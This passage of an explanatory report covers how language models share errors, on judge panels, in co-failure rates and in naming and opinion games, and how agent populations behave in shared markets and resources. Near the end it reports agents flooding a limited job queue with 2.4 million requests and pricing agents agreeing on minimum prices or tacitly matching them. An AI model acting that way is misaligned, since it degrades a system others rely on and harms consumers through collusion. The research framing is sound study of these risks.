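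Kim and colleagues used the résumé ratings to simulate 20 firms, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants as rated by a randomly chosen model. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen interviewees at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so shared errors may account for only part of the difference.

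### Panels of judges

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, cited earlier for its effective number of 2.2, also measured how much accuracy a panel of models loses when its members share mistakes. Nine models from seven model families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it. The nine models' majority vote was correct 72.0% of the time. A simulation with the same individual error patterns but independent votes predicted about 94%.

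| Task | Majority of nine judges | Predicted under independence | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence relations (MNLI) | 72.0% | 94.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence relations (SNLI) | 77.7% | 91.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 96.3% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better AI answer (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 99.5% | 95.5% |

The last column somewhat overstates how well a single judge would do, because the best judge can be identified only after the correct answers are known. Still, the panel fell well short of the prediction on all four tasks. On the main task, all nine judges were wrong about the same 51 sentence pairs. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time.

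Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings, since people disagreed about many of the sentences. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the effective number of judges was still only 2.67. Rewording the instructions hardly changed the result, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average error correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. The most similar pair of judges, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies.

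Agreement among repeated answers from one model is also weak evidence that the answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions, with 50 answers per question in each run. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the science questions. That answer was wrong on 48% of those questions. In a smaller comparison, two of three Claude models chose the same wrong answers as GPT models more often than chance would explain.

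### When every model is wrong

If every model in a group gets a question wrong, neither a vote nor a router (a program that decides which model should answer each question) can select the right answer. The accuracy of any system that only chooses among its members' answers is therefore at most 1 minus the co-failure rate, the share of questions that every model gets wrong.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the co-failure rate for 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics questions (5.2%), so no method of choosing among their answers could have scored above 94.8%. Chen then tried to predict the co-failure rate from how often pairs of models fail together, mainly using a Gaussian copula, the model described earlier in which hidden scores follow a bell curve.

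| Method | Share of questions that all 67 models get wrong |
|---|---|
| Gaussian copula with one shared factor, using the observed correlation (0.53) by mistake | 0.16% |
| Gaussian copula with one shared factor, using the latent correlation (0.78) | 2.1% |
| Gaussian copula with a separate latent correlation for every pair | 2.3% |
| Clayton copula, which allows more joint extremes | 2.6% |
| Observed | 5.2% |

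Most of the error in the top row comes from using the observed correlation instead of the latent one. Chen reports making this mistake in an earlier version of the analysis. Even the correct calculations predict only about half of the observed rate.

The average correlation between pairs can understate co-failure because a few questions that every model gets wrong barely affect it. Suppose each model errs on 20% of questions. A common flaw makes every model fail on 3% of questions, and the models err independently on the rest. The error correlation between any two models is only 0.12. With three models, the Gaussian copula fitted to that correlation predicts a co-failure rate of 2.3%, but the true rate is 3.5%. With 67 models, it predicts less than one in a million, but the true rate is still 3%. The correlation between pairs does not separate failures caused by the common flaw, which remain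 as the group grows, from coincidental joint failures, which disappear.

The size of the gap in Chen's data is uncertain because it depends on only 17 questions. The 95% confidence interval for the co-failure rate runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. A wrong answer key would also make all 67 models appear to fail at once. If nine of the 17 questions had wrong keys, the corrected rate would be about 2.4%, close to the prediction, although the prediction would fall a little too. Chen found a similar gap on programming tasks, which were graded by running the code, with a co-failure rate of 7.9%.

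Multiple-choice questions greatly lower the measured co-failure rate, because among 67 models at least one will usually guess the right answer. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without answer options, the rate was 12.7%. Multiple-choice benchmarks are therefore a poor guide to how often models fail together at tasks such as writing code or reports, where guessing rarely succeeds.

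A low co-failure rate doesn't guarantee that combining models will help. Among 15 models tested on a mix of easier questions, the best was right 92.3% of the time, and at least one was right 96.7% of the time. Chen tested four routers on this mix, and they closed almost none of the 4.4-point gap. The wording of a question gave little indication of which model would get it right.

### Is it only that some questions are hard?

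Eckhardt and Lee's result suggests that models might fail together simply because some questions are hard for anyone, even if the models share no particular bias. This objection applies to all these measurements. Researchers have tried to remove the effect of difficulty, but their results appear to conflict.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about each sentence pair. With the pairs sorted into three bands of difficulty, it attributed only 6.8% of the gap between 72% and 94% to difficulty. With ten narrower bands, the share rose to 13.5%, and it ranged from 13% to 34% across the datasets.

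*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) reached nearly the opposite result with 395 models and 27,842 questions. After allowing for accuracy, the median agreement between two models was 0.498, where 0 is the level expected by chance. After an adjustment for question difficulty, the median correlation was −0.018. Only about 4% of possible model pairs had answered enough of the same questions to be compared.

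Zinner estimated difficulty from the models' own results, using an item response model, which psychologists developed to score exams. In the notation of Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, the probability that model j answers question i correctly is

P(right) = σ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ),

where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the question is, aᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The difference between a model's actual result (1 or 0) and this probability is its residual. If two models' residuals are correlated, they succeed and fail together more than ability and difficulty explain.

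Jo and colleagues applied this adjustment to the two question collections that Kim and colleagues had used. The correlations shrank sharply, and some turned slightly negative. But Jo and colleagues warn against concluding that the models share no biases. If all the models have learned the same falsehood, they all fail the questions about it. The adjustment then treats those questions as hard, which removes the shared error from the residuals.

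The adjustment itself makes this problem worse. Fitting dᵢ by the standard method, with the usual logistic curve, makes the models' residuals on question i sum to zero. The average covariance over all pairs of models must then be zero or negative, whatever the models have in common. This holds only approximately for variants of the method, but a median near zero is still close to what the procedure would produce by itself. The residuals can show that some models are more alike than others, but they are much less able to show a bias that all the models share.

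Jo and colleagues demonstrated the effect by changing which models they included. When the data contained only OpenAI models, those models appeared unrelated to one another. Correlations among them emerged as the researchers added models from other companies. The same happened with 40 random forests, a simpler kind of prediction program, which looked unrelated until the data included other kinds of programs. Jo and colleagues also prove that, for any pattern of joint errors, there is some set of hidden factors that makes the errors independent once those factors are accounted for. The analyst therefore has to decide what should count as difficulty on grounds other than the data.

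| Data | Measure of difficulty | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine judges, 1,000 sentence pairs | Disagreement among 100 people | Accuracy 22 points below prediction | 86% to 93% of the gap unexplained |
| Zinner's 395 models, 27,842 existing questions | The models' own results | Median agreement 0.498 | Median correlation −0.018 |
| Jo and colleagues, Kim and colleagues' two question collections | The models' own results | Mostly positive correlations | Much smaller, some negative |

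The measures in the table aren't interchangeable, so one row can't be subtracted from another. An accuracy gap depends on the size of the panel and how votes combine, whereas a correlation describes pairs. Zinner's models and questions were also different from the nine judges'. The results are compatible if many questions are hard for language models but not especially controversial among people. Human disagreement would then explain few of the joint errors, and a measure of difficulty learned from the models would explain nearly all of them. One would expect a bias that comes from similar training to appear in such questions, but some of them could be hard for language models for another reason.

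Numerical estimates can also test the objection, because difficulty should make errors larger but doesn't alone determine whether answers are too high or too low. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared 15 small models on estimation questions. The average errors of two models had a correlation of 0.83, or 0.60 to 0.69 after removing a general tendency for errors to vary with the size of the true answer. The models therefore tended to err in the same direction on the same questions. Averaging all 15 models' answers did not reduce the shared part of the error, which would have shrunk almost fourfold if the models' biases had been independent. Removing the 5.5% of questions that may have had wrong answer keys changed the models' average error by only about 5%, so wrong keys were not the main cause. This is good evidence of shared bias, at least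 among small models.

Repeated runs of one model fit the theory of a shared factor. The runs shared the same bias on each question but were otherwise almost independent. After the researchers subtracted the average error on each question, the remaining errors of two runs had correlations between −0.01 and 0.03.

Zinner also tested ten models on 1,500 new questions. After adjustment for difficulty, models from different families still had a small positive dependence of 0.068 (interval 0.039 to 0.093). The arithmetic described above lowers the estimate, so it can't have produced this result. The groups of models that failed together hardly matched the companies that built them. Jo and colleagues, by contrast, found that openly available models formed two clusters that roughly followed developer and model family. The two studies covered different models, and Zinner's comparison of existing results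 included only six families.

### Relying on a vote, or looking for a remedy

The unadjusted figures are the right ones for deciding whether to rely on a vote, because a vote that fails on a hard question is just as wrong as one that fails because the models share training data. Putting Zinner's −0.018 into the formula for the effective number of agents would make a panel look at least as good as independent voters, even though the same models agreed far more than chance would explain in the unadjusted data. The useful measurements for a vote are how often a majority is wrong and how often every member is wrong on questions like those the panel will face.

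How to reduce those errors depends on their cause. If a question lacks information that any solver would need, switching models won't help, but supplying the information might. If the models have learned the same misconception from similar training data, a model with different training might avoid it. A later section covers trials of choosing models for variety. Correlation adjusted for difficulty can help identify the cause, as long as the measure of difficulty doesn't itself reflect the shared bias that the adjustment is meant to reveal.

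A lower correlation is also not the same as fewer joint errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the probability that two checkers both accept a false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)],

where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates on false claims. Suppose two checkers each err 20% of the time and have a correlation of 0.36. Both then accept 9.8% of false claims. Replacing one with a checker that has the same error rate but a correlation of only 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. If the replacement errs 25% of the time, the figure is 9.5%, and most of the gain is lost.

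Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern when they inferred the judgments of 15 open models from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When they used another method to read the internal activity, pairing across families lowered the correlation but slightly raised joint acceptance.

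Zinner tested the prediction that giving models different sources of evidence would reduce the overlap between their failures more than switching to another model would. The prediction failed in both tests. However, each switch to another model also changed the service that ran it, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the model itself.

### What benchmarks leave out

A benchmark gives every model the same question, which suits the study of votes and backups, but deployed agents often have different tasks. If 1,000 agents each handle a different customer's refund, one difficult request affects only the agent that receives it, while a misleading line in their common instructions could affect them all. The number of failures per day depends on how often agents err together on different inputs, which the correlations reported above don't measure. Those correlations could overstate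 the risk on ordinary days and entirely miss the risk from a change to the instructions.

Most benchmark questions also have clean inputs. In one of Zinner's experiments, adding a severe conflict between instructions made joint failures 4.3 times as common. Giving the models the same faulty but recoverable evidence had a much weaker effect, and in the newer panel of six models the data were compatible with no effect. The severe conflict was a deliberate stress test, so the factor of 4.3 does not measure how often such conflicts occur in practice.

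Questions outside a benchmark usually have no answer key. Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial substitute that uses pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so two models that accept both must share an error, even if nobody knows which claim is true. In the worst case they studied, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this check could prove that at least 11% were. It can't detect a shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

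The main limitation of these benchmarks is that the models never see one another's answers, so the results can't be used to estimate the majority force β. Two populations with identical benchmark results could behave very differently if the agents in only one of them can see one another's decisions.

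## Experiments: how groups of agents settle on a common choice

Researchers have used games to measure influence between agents. In these games, agents repeatedly choose between equally good options and learn something about what others chose. Any pattern in the results therefore comes from the agents and how they interact. Two groups of researchers reached conclusions that seem to conflict. One found that larger populations settle more reliably on one particular option, and the other found that agreement breaks down once a population exceeds a certain size.

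### The naming game

The naming game models how a convention, such as a shared name for a new object, can arise without anyone imposing it. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran it with language models. In each interaction, a program picks two agents at random, and both choose a name from the same list. Each agent gains 100 points if the names match and loses 50 if they differ, then sees what its partner chose.

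Each agent starts with an empty memory and stores only its last five interactions. The prompt gives it the goal of maximising its own points and doesn't mention a wider population, so the agent has no reason to seek agreement with anyone but its current partner.

Populations of 24 Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, choosing from ten letters, each agreed on one letter within about 15 rounds. A round has as many interactions as there are agents. Populations of the older Llama 2 took longer. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement in a similar number of rounds.

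Agreement spreads because agents repeat what worked. In a version of the experiment with two letters, Llama 3.1 agents that matched their partner in their first interaction chose the same letter again 99.4% of the time. After a mismatch, they switched to their partner's letter 97.3% of the time.

### A preference that single agents don't show

Some letters won far more often than others, which would not happen if all were equivalent. The agents' first-move preferences partly explain this. When the list contained the whole alphabet, most agents chose A on their first move, and the population settled on A. But when the list had ten letters and excluded A, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 agents showed no detectable first-move preference, and their populations still favoured some letters.

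Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the cause in Llama 3.1 agents choosing between Q and M. The agents chose M 50.8% of the time in their first interaction and 48.7% in their second, neither of which differs significantly from 50%. In their third interaction, they chose M 56.3% of the time.

The preference appeared because the model responded differently when the two letters were swapped throughout an agent's history. After an agent played M against Q and then Q against M, failing both times, it chose M next 84.8% of the time. When the letters in this history were swapped, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time, though a model that treated the letters alike would have chosen Q 84.8% of the time. Testing an agent with an empty memory can't reveal this difference.

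### How few agents can overturn a convention

In another experiment, the whole population had already agreed on a letter when the researchers introduced committed agents, which always played the other letter. With enough committed agents, the other agents switched to that letter. The share required ranged from 2% in one Llama 3 population (one agent in 48) to 67% in a Llama 2 population. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the Llama 3 agents had a shorter memory. In experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%.

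A convention was easier to overturn if it used the letter that the population would have been less likely to choose in the first place. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned such a letter without any committed agents.

A population that one committed agent can convert is far outside the range of the bounds for weakly dependent agents.

### Larger groups and more certain outcomes

The same three researchers and a colleague then studied the effect of group size in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026). Each population consisted of copies of one model, which was GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Microsoft's Phi-4 or Alibaba's QwQ-32B (called Qwen in the paper). The agents chose between two words from one of eleven pairs, such as "man" and "woman", most of which had a social meaning. The game gave the words no context, so agreeing on one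 expressed no opinion about people.

Querying a language model for every move would be too expensive in a population of thousands. But with two words, an interaction has only four possible results, so a memory of up to five interactions can be in

1 + 4 + 4² + 4³ + 4⁴ + 4⁵ = 1,365

states. Flint and colleagues extracted the probability that each model assigns to each word in every state. Simulated agents then chose at random according to these stored probabilities. This allowed populations of up to a million agents, according to Quadir, in a statement from City St George's, University of London.

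Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) checked this shortcut in the first version of their paper. For one model and word pair, they compared the stored probabilities with 1,000 live answers in each of 64 memory states. The two differed significantly in four states, when about three would be expected by chance. Populations of live agents also closely matched the simulated ones in three combinations of model and word pair.

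In populations of 24, interaction changed the agents' individual preferences in three ways:

- It amplified some. Individual Llama and GPT-4o agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and their populations settled on "Mexican" more often than the individual preference alone would suggest.
- It created others. Agents of both models had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but their populations favoured "African".
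- It reversed others. Individual agents of both models preferred "straight" to "gay", but their populations usually settled on "gay".

Flint and colleagues counted an agent as neutral if its first choice was within about 0.7 percentage points of an even split, so some apparently new preferences in large populations could be amplified versions of a tiny initial one. But amplification can't explain the reversals. In the standard naming game, where each agent has a fixed bias, populations only amplify that bias, so the reversals must come from how the models respond to their memories.

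The Llama populations reversed their preference between "straight" and "gay" only when they had at least six agents. In a very small group, a few lucky early matches can settle the outcome, and those matches mostly reflect the agents' first choices. In a larger group, agents go through many more matches and mismatches before one word can win, so how they respond to them matters more. A developer who tested one agent, or a group of five, would have predicted the wrong word for a group of a thousand.

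The result also depended on the model. Individual agents of all four models had nearly the same preference between "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his".

Larger populations were more predictable. The table shows how often GPT-4o populations chose "African" over "White".

| Number of agents | Share of runs that settled on "African" |
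|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% (rounded) |

Flint and colleagues define the critical size as the number of agents beyond which every run that reaches agreement ends on the same word. It ranged from 2 agents when Llama chose between "short" and "tall" to about 10,000 when Qwen chose between "Black" and "White". These results come from a limited number of runs, and even if 1,000 runs all end on one word, the data are still compatible with a 0.3% chance of the other.

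### The mean-field prediction

The mean-field limit of the naming game tracks the share of agents in each memory state. Let x_k be the share in state k, and let P_k(i, j) be the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. Then

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼP_k(i, j).

The first term counts agents that leave state k, since each interaction changes an agent's memory, and the double sum counts those that enter it. Multiplying xᵢ by xⱼ treats the two partners' memories as independent, which is reasonable when the population is so large that partners' histories rarely overlap.

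At a fixed point, the shares no longer change:

x_k = Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼP_k(i, j).

If an agent that remembers five matches on a word always chooses it again, complete agreement on either word is a fixed point. The agreement is stable, and so lasts, if dissent by a few agents dies out rather than spreads.

The 2025 version of the paper lists how fast a small disturbance to an agreement would grow or shrink in a very large Llama population. If the population agreed on "straight", the disturbance would grow by about 29% in the time it takes each agent to play once on average, so the agreement would collapse. If the population agreed on "gay", the disturbance would shrink by about 6% in the same time. This explains why large Llama populations always reversed their initial preference.

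When GPT-4o agents choose between "White" and "African", agreement on either word is stable. A large population that starts with empty memories settles on "African", but one that had already agreed on "White" would keep using it. The outcome is therefore certain only for a given starting point, so a guarantee would have to specify the agents' initial memories.

Agreement is not always possible. For Llama choosing between "less" and "more", agreement on either word is unstable, and large populations kept using both.

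Flint and colleagues predicted the behaviour of whole populations from measurements of single agents, but they had to measure agents in every possible memory state. This quickly becomes impractical as memory grows. A memory of ten interactions would have about 1.4 million states, and agents that remember free-form conversations have far too many to list.

### Agents that see the whole group

De Marzo and colleagues, whose majority force β appeared in the theory of influence, ran a different experiment. Half the agents start with one opinion and half with another. The program picks one agent at a time, shows it a list of all its "friends" with each one's random name and current opinion, and asks only which opinion it wants to support. The agent has no memory, receives no reward and doesn't see its own previous opinion.

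The two opinions were labelled k and z. The program randomly swapped the labels between updates so that neither opinion could benefit if the models were slightly biased towards one letter.

The S-shaped curve from the Curie–Weiss model fitted nine of the ten language models. The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which tended to go against small majorities. In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo agents reached unanimity in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku agents never did.

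De Marzo and colleagues distinguish three regimes for a group of N agents, depending on β. If β is below 1, no lasting majority forms. If β is between 1 and roughly ½ ln N, a lasting majority forms but some agents keep dissenting. Above that range, the group soon becomes unanimous.

The upper boundary follows from how often an agent chooses the other opinion when everyone else agrees. Under the adoption curve, this happens with probability about e^(−2β), so the expected number of dissenters is about Ne^(−2β), which falls to one when β = ½ ln N. Above this boundary, the time to reach unanimity grows logarithmically with N. Below it, the time grows exponentially, so a large group may never become unanimous in practice.

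For most models, β also fell as the group grew. The critical group size is the size at which β reaches the boundary. The last column below is calculated from the formula.

| Model | Critical group size | Majority force β at that size |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 1,000 | above 3.5 in a group of 1,000 |

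Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, reports the same sizes from the 2026 *Science Advances* version and notes that the limit for GPT-4 Turbo may exceed 1,000. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku failed to follow the majority even in groups of 20.

A model may have a weak majority force (β) because it can't tell which opinion is more common in a long list. De Marzo and colleagues tested this by asking models for the most frequent letter in a sequence. With 501 letters and splits between 40–60 and 60–40, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 75%. GPT-4 Turbo still followed majorities far more strongly in the opinion experiment, so differences in counting ability don't explain the differences in β.

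### Why the results don't conflict

Flint and colleagues use "critical size" to mean the group size at which the winning word becomes certain, while De Marzo and colleagues use it to mean the group size at which unanimity becomes unlikely.

| | Flint and colleagues | De Marzo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What an agent sees | Its last five interactions | Everyone else's current opinion |
| How agents interact | In random pairs | One agent at a time responds to the group |
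| Reward for matching | Yes | No |
| Preference between options | Kept | Removed by swapping labels |
| What the researchers measured | Which word wins, if the group agrees | Whether the group becomes unanimous |
| Effect of a larger group | The winner is more certain | Unanimity is less likely |

In the naming game, an agent's information doesn't depend on the size of the population, so an agent with a given memory behaves the same way among 10 agents as among 10,000. A larger population mainly reduces the influence of chance. In De Marzo and colleagues' experiment, every additional agent lengthens the list that the others read, and most models followed the majority less closely when the list was long. Flint and colleagues say the experiments are not directly comparable because of this difference in information.

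De Marzo and colleagues swapped the labels, which made each opinion equally likely to win at any group size, so their experiment could not have shown that the winner becomes easier to predict in larger groups. Flint and colleagues used only the runs that reached agreement to calculate how often each word won. Some of their large populations failed to agree, as with Llama and the words "less" and "more".

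A group that fails to become unanimous may still be very one-sided. With β = 2 and 1,000 agents, the Curie–Weiss model predicts about 979 agents on one side and 21 on the other. De Marzo and colleagues would classify this as partial coordination, but for a vote or a market the result would be almost the same as unanimity. The majority disappears only if β falls below 1, which happened for some of the models as their groups grew.

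### Newer models and meaningful options

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the opinion experiment with nine other models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They used 100 pairs of options, most of them political, and kept the models' preferences instead of removing them. For almost all models and pairs, the probability of choosing the first option followed

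½[1 + tanh(β(m + b))],

where m is the group's average opinion and b is the model's bias. (The lean h in the earlier section equals βb.)

As in the earlier Curie–Weiss example, a group with β above 1 can stay stuck on its disfavoured option if the bias is small enough. The exact condition is

|b| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. When β = 2, the limit on b is about 0.27. An agent facing an evenly divided group could then choose its preferred option up to 74% of the time, and a large group could still stay locked into the other one. When β = 3, that figure rises to 93%.

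Groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents that started evenly divided between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" consistently moved towards gender self-identification. When 80% of the agents started on biological sex classification, either option could win, and when 90% did, biological sex classification almost always won. When the choice was between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the groups moved to renewable energy whatever the initial split.

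This formula predicts that groups could get stuck on more than 60% of the option pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. To test the prediction, the researchers chose 20 pairs for each model and started groups with 95% of agents on the disfavoured option. The formula distinguished the groups that stayed on that option from those that returned to the favoured one.

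Temporary pressure can have the same lasting effect. The researchers added 35 stubborn agents, which never change their opinion, to a group of 50 Gemma agents and later removed them. On gender, the group kept the opinion the stubborn agents had imposed, although no agent had any memory of them. On energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. For some option pairs, stubborn agents numbering less than 10% of the group's size were enough to tip the group, as a small committed minority could in the naming game.

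In the newer models, the majority force did not weaken in the same way as groups grew. For three of them, β stayed about the same or rose slightly between 20 and 500 agents, while the bias tended to shrink. The follow-up used both different models and meaningful options, so it doesn't show which change was responsible. The critical sizes of 30 to 1,000 may not apply to newer models. Unanimity would still have a size limit. If β stayed at 3, the boundary ½ ln N would overtake it at about 400 agents, although a large majority would persist beyond that size.

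### Mixed groups and higher stakes

Each of these populations consisted of copies of a single model. The follow-up found that most pairs of models tended to prefer the same options, so mixing models might not cancel their biases. Overlapping training data may be one reason for these shared preferences.

A group can tip towards one option even when its members' preferences are evenly opposed. Suppose β is 2 for every agent, and half the agents prefer A while the other half prefer B, each choosing its favourite 77% of the time when the group is evenly split. The mean-field equation predicts that a large group would tip to a division of about 96 to 4. The starting split and early chance events would determine which option won. This calculation assumes that every agent sees the whole group and responds to it equally strongly, which may not hold if the agents run on different models.

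Most of the models are from 2024 or 2025, and none are from 2026. The follow-up also turned off or minimized the newer models' step-by-step reasoning. An agent that reasons at length might notice that when a choice is arbitrary, the majority's pick is no evidence that one option is better, or it might find more reasons to conform.

The agents also had little at stake. Points in the naming game had no use outside it, and the opinion experiments had no correct answer or practical consequences. Agents doing real work can often check a claim, and they may serve users with differing interests. Flint and colleagues made the setting somewhat more realistic by letting agents briefly justify their choices to each other. Larger groups still developed stronger preferences, but the researchers did not establish whether reversals also occur there.

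The wording of a prompt can also change the result. In the earlier opinion experiment, two of five prompts gave Llama 3 70B a very different adoption curve. In the follow-up, the curve kept its shape under all five prompts tested, but β and the bias changed enough that some groups could get stuck under one prompt but not another. A developer therefore has to measure a model's majority force with the prompt, options and information the agents will actually have, rather than reuse a value measured under other conditions.

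## Experiments: agents sharing markets and resources

Agents that share a queue, a budget or a market often lose out when they all make the same choice, unlike the agents in the previous section's games.

### The same choice without a message

Eighteen of Anthropic's 30 game-building agents chose the same branch name, "mvp-game-loop", so two agents picked at random from the 30 would have the same name at least 35% of the time. The agents had all come online at the same time, so they probably did not copy each other. Agents with the same model, instructions and context all have the same probability of choosing any given answer. If that probability is 60% for "mvp-game-loop", about 18 of 30 agents will choose it, even though each chooses independently.

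Similar agents can also fail when they try to avoid a clash. If 18 agents notice that others want the same name and each adds "-2" to it, they clash again. To choose differently, an agent needs something the others lack, such as its own serial number.

In a writing workshop, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. In another experiment, each agent had to create something impressive, and over half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. These agents could talk to one another, yet those with similar projects ran into similar failures. Anthropic picked these examples from many experiments and doesn't report how often agents made varied choices, so we can't use the examples to estimate how often agents make the same choice.

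A plan can also fail because every agent follows it. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player always gains in the current round by defecting, but everyone does worse if all defect than if all cooperate. Anthropic's agents, which could communicate in this game, settled on the same strategy and all defected at once, which sharply reduced their rewards. Anthropic doesn't describe the strategy, but a simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose each player gets 3 points a round if all cooperate and 1 if all defect, while a lone defector gets 5. An agent might plan to cooperate for eight rounds and then defect, hoping for 5 points in round nine, but if every agent has that plan, each gets 1 in that round.

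### A flooded queue and a neglected budget

Anthropic also asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited capacity. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they set up background programs that contacted the system 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,500. It would take only 22 such programs to generate that many requests in an hour.

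The incentives alone might explain this result. Each extra request improves an agent's chance of getting a job through but slows the system for everyone, which is the kind of loss that the price of anarchy measures. A group of different agents might have flooded the queue too. A comparison with mixed models would help separate the effect of incentives from that of shared biases, but Anthropic doesn't report one.

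Agents can also waste a shared resource by doing too little. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave 4 to 16 researchers a shared overnight budget for AI computation that was too small for all their jobs. The table shows the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible plan's value, averaged over the scenarios.

| Who manages the jobs | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
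|---|---|---|
| One agent per researcher, no messages | 7% | 2% |
| One agent per researcher, with messages | 30% | 12% |
| A single agent for everyone | 64% | 32% |

In the teams with messages, a smaller share of agents took part as the team grew. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, it fell from 82% to 25%. Larger teams also faced different scenarios, so size may not be the only cause.

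Letting agents message each other does not always help. In a simulated clinic, agents had to find appointments for urgent patients in a full calendar. Opus 5 teams succeeded for 81.0% of patients without direct messages and 69.5% with them. The teams without direct messages could still read shared patient notes.

### Agreement, tacit collusion and similarity

In Anthropic's pricing game, described earlier, sellers with a private channel agreed on minimum prices, and sellers without one still matched each other's prices through a public listings board. One seller with a channel had pointed out in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Three different mechanisms can produce matching prices:

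- In an agreement, the sellers communicate a joint plan.
- In tacit collusion, they communicate no plan, but each keeps its price high because it expects rivals to answer a cut with cuts of their own.
- With similarity alone, they choose the same price because they have the same model, costs and instructions, and none of them considers how the others will respond.

The difference matters in law because, as Lee (2026) notes in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, competition law generally requires an agreement. Identical prices don't even prove that prices are too high, since sellers with equal costs would also charge the same price under full competition.

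Tacit collusion works only if sellers care enough about the future. Let H be a seller's profit per round while everyone keeps the price high, U its profit in the round when it undercuts the others, and C its profit per round under competition. Let δ be the value it places on next round's profit relative to this round's. In the standard version, which Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, use for their theory, one cut leads to competitive prices for ever. Keeping the price high then pays if

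δ ≥ (U − H) / (U − C).

In Lee's simulated market, four sellers each earn 0.20 a round at the price that maximises their joint profit. A seller that undercuts the others by charging 1.50 earns 0.34 in that round, while under competition each seller earns 0.08 a round. Undercutting is therefore unprofitable for any seller with a discount factor δ of at least 0.14/0.26, or about 0.54.

An investigator who can change the market can tell the three mechanisms apart. The table gives the result expected when each mechanism acts alone, though real agents may combine them.

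| Change to the market | Agreement | Tacit collusion | Similarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block all messages | Price probably falls | Price stays high | No change |
| Hide rivals' prices | Agreement is harder to enforce | Price falls | No change |
| Force one seller to cut its price | Rivals probably retaliate | Rivals retaliate | Rivals don't react |
| Replace rivals with programs that never react | No partner to agree with | Agent learns to undercut | No change |

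Prices still matched after Anthropic blocked the sellers' messages, so the sellers didn't need an explicit agreement. Hiding the listings board as well would have helped distinguish tacit collusion from similarity between the sellers.

Lee's data contain a clear case of similarity between sellers running on the same model. In each market, four sellers that could not communicate set prices for 200 rounds. All 220 sellers that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 opened at 2.50, and all 220 that ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened at 3.00. No seller had seen a rival's price yet, so none could have been responding to one. Both prices were above 2.05, the level that maximises joint profit, and far above the competitive price of 1.33.

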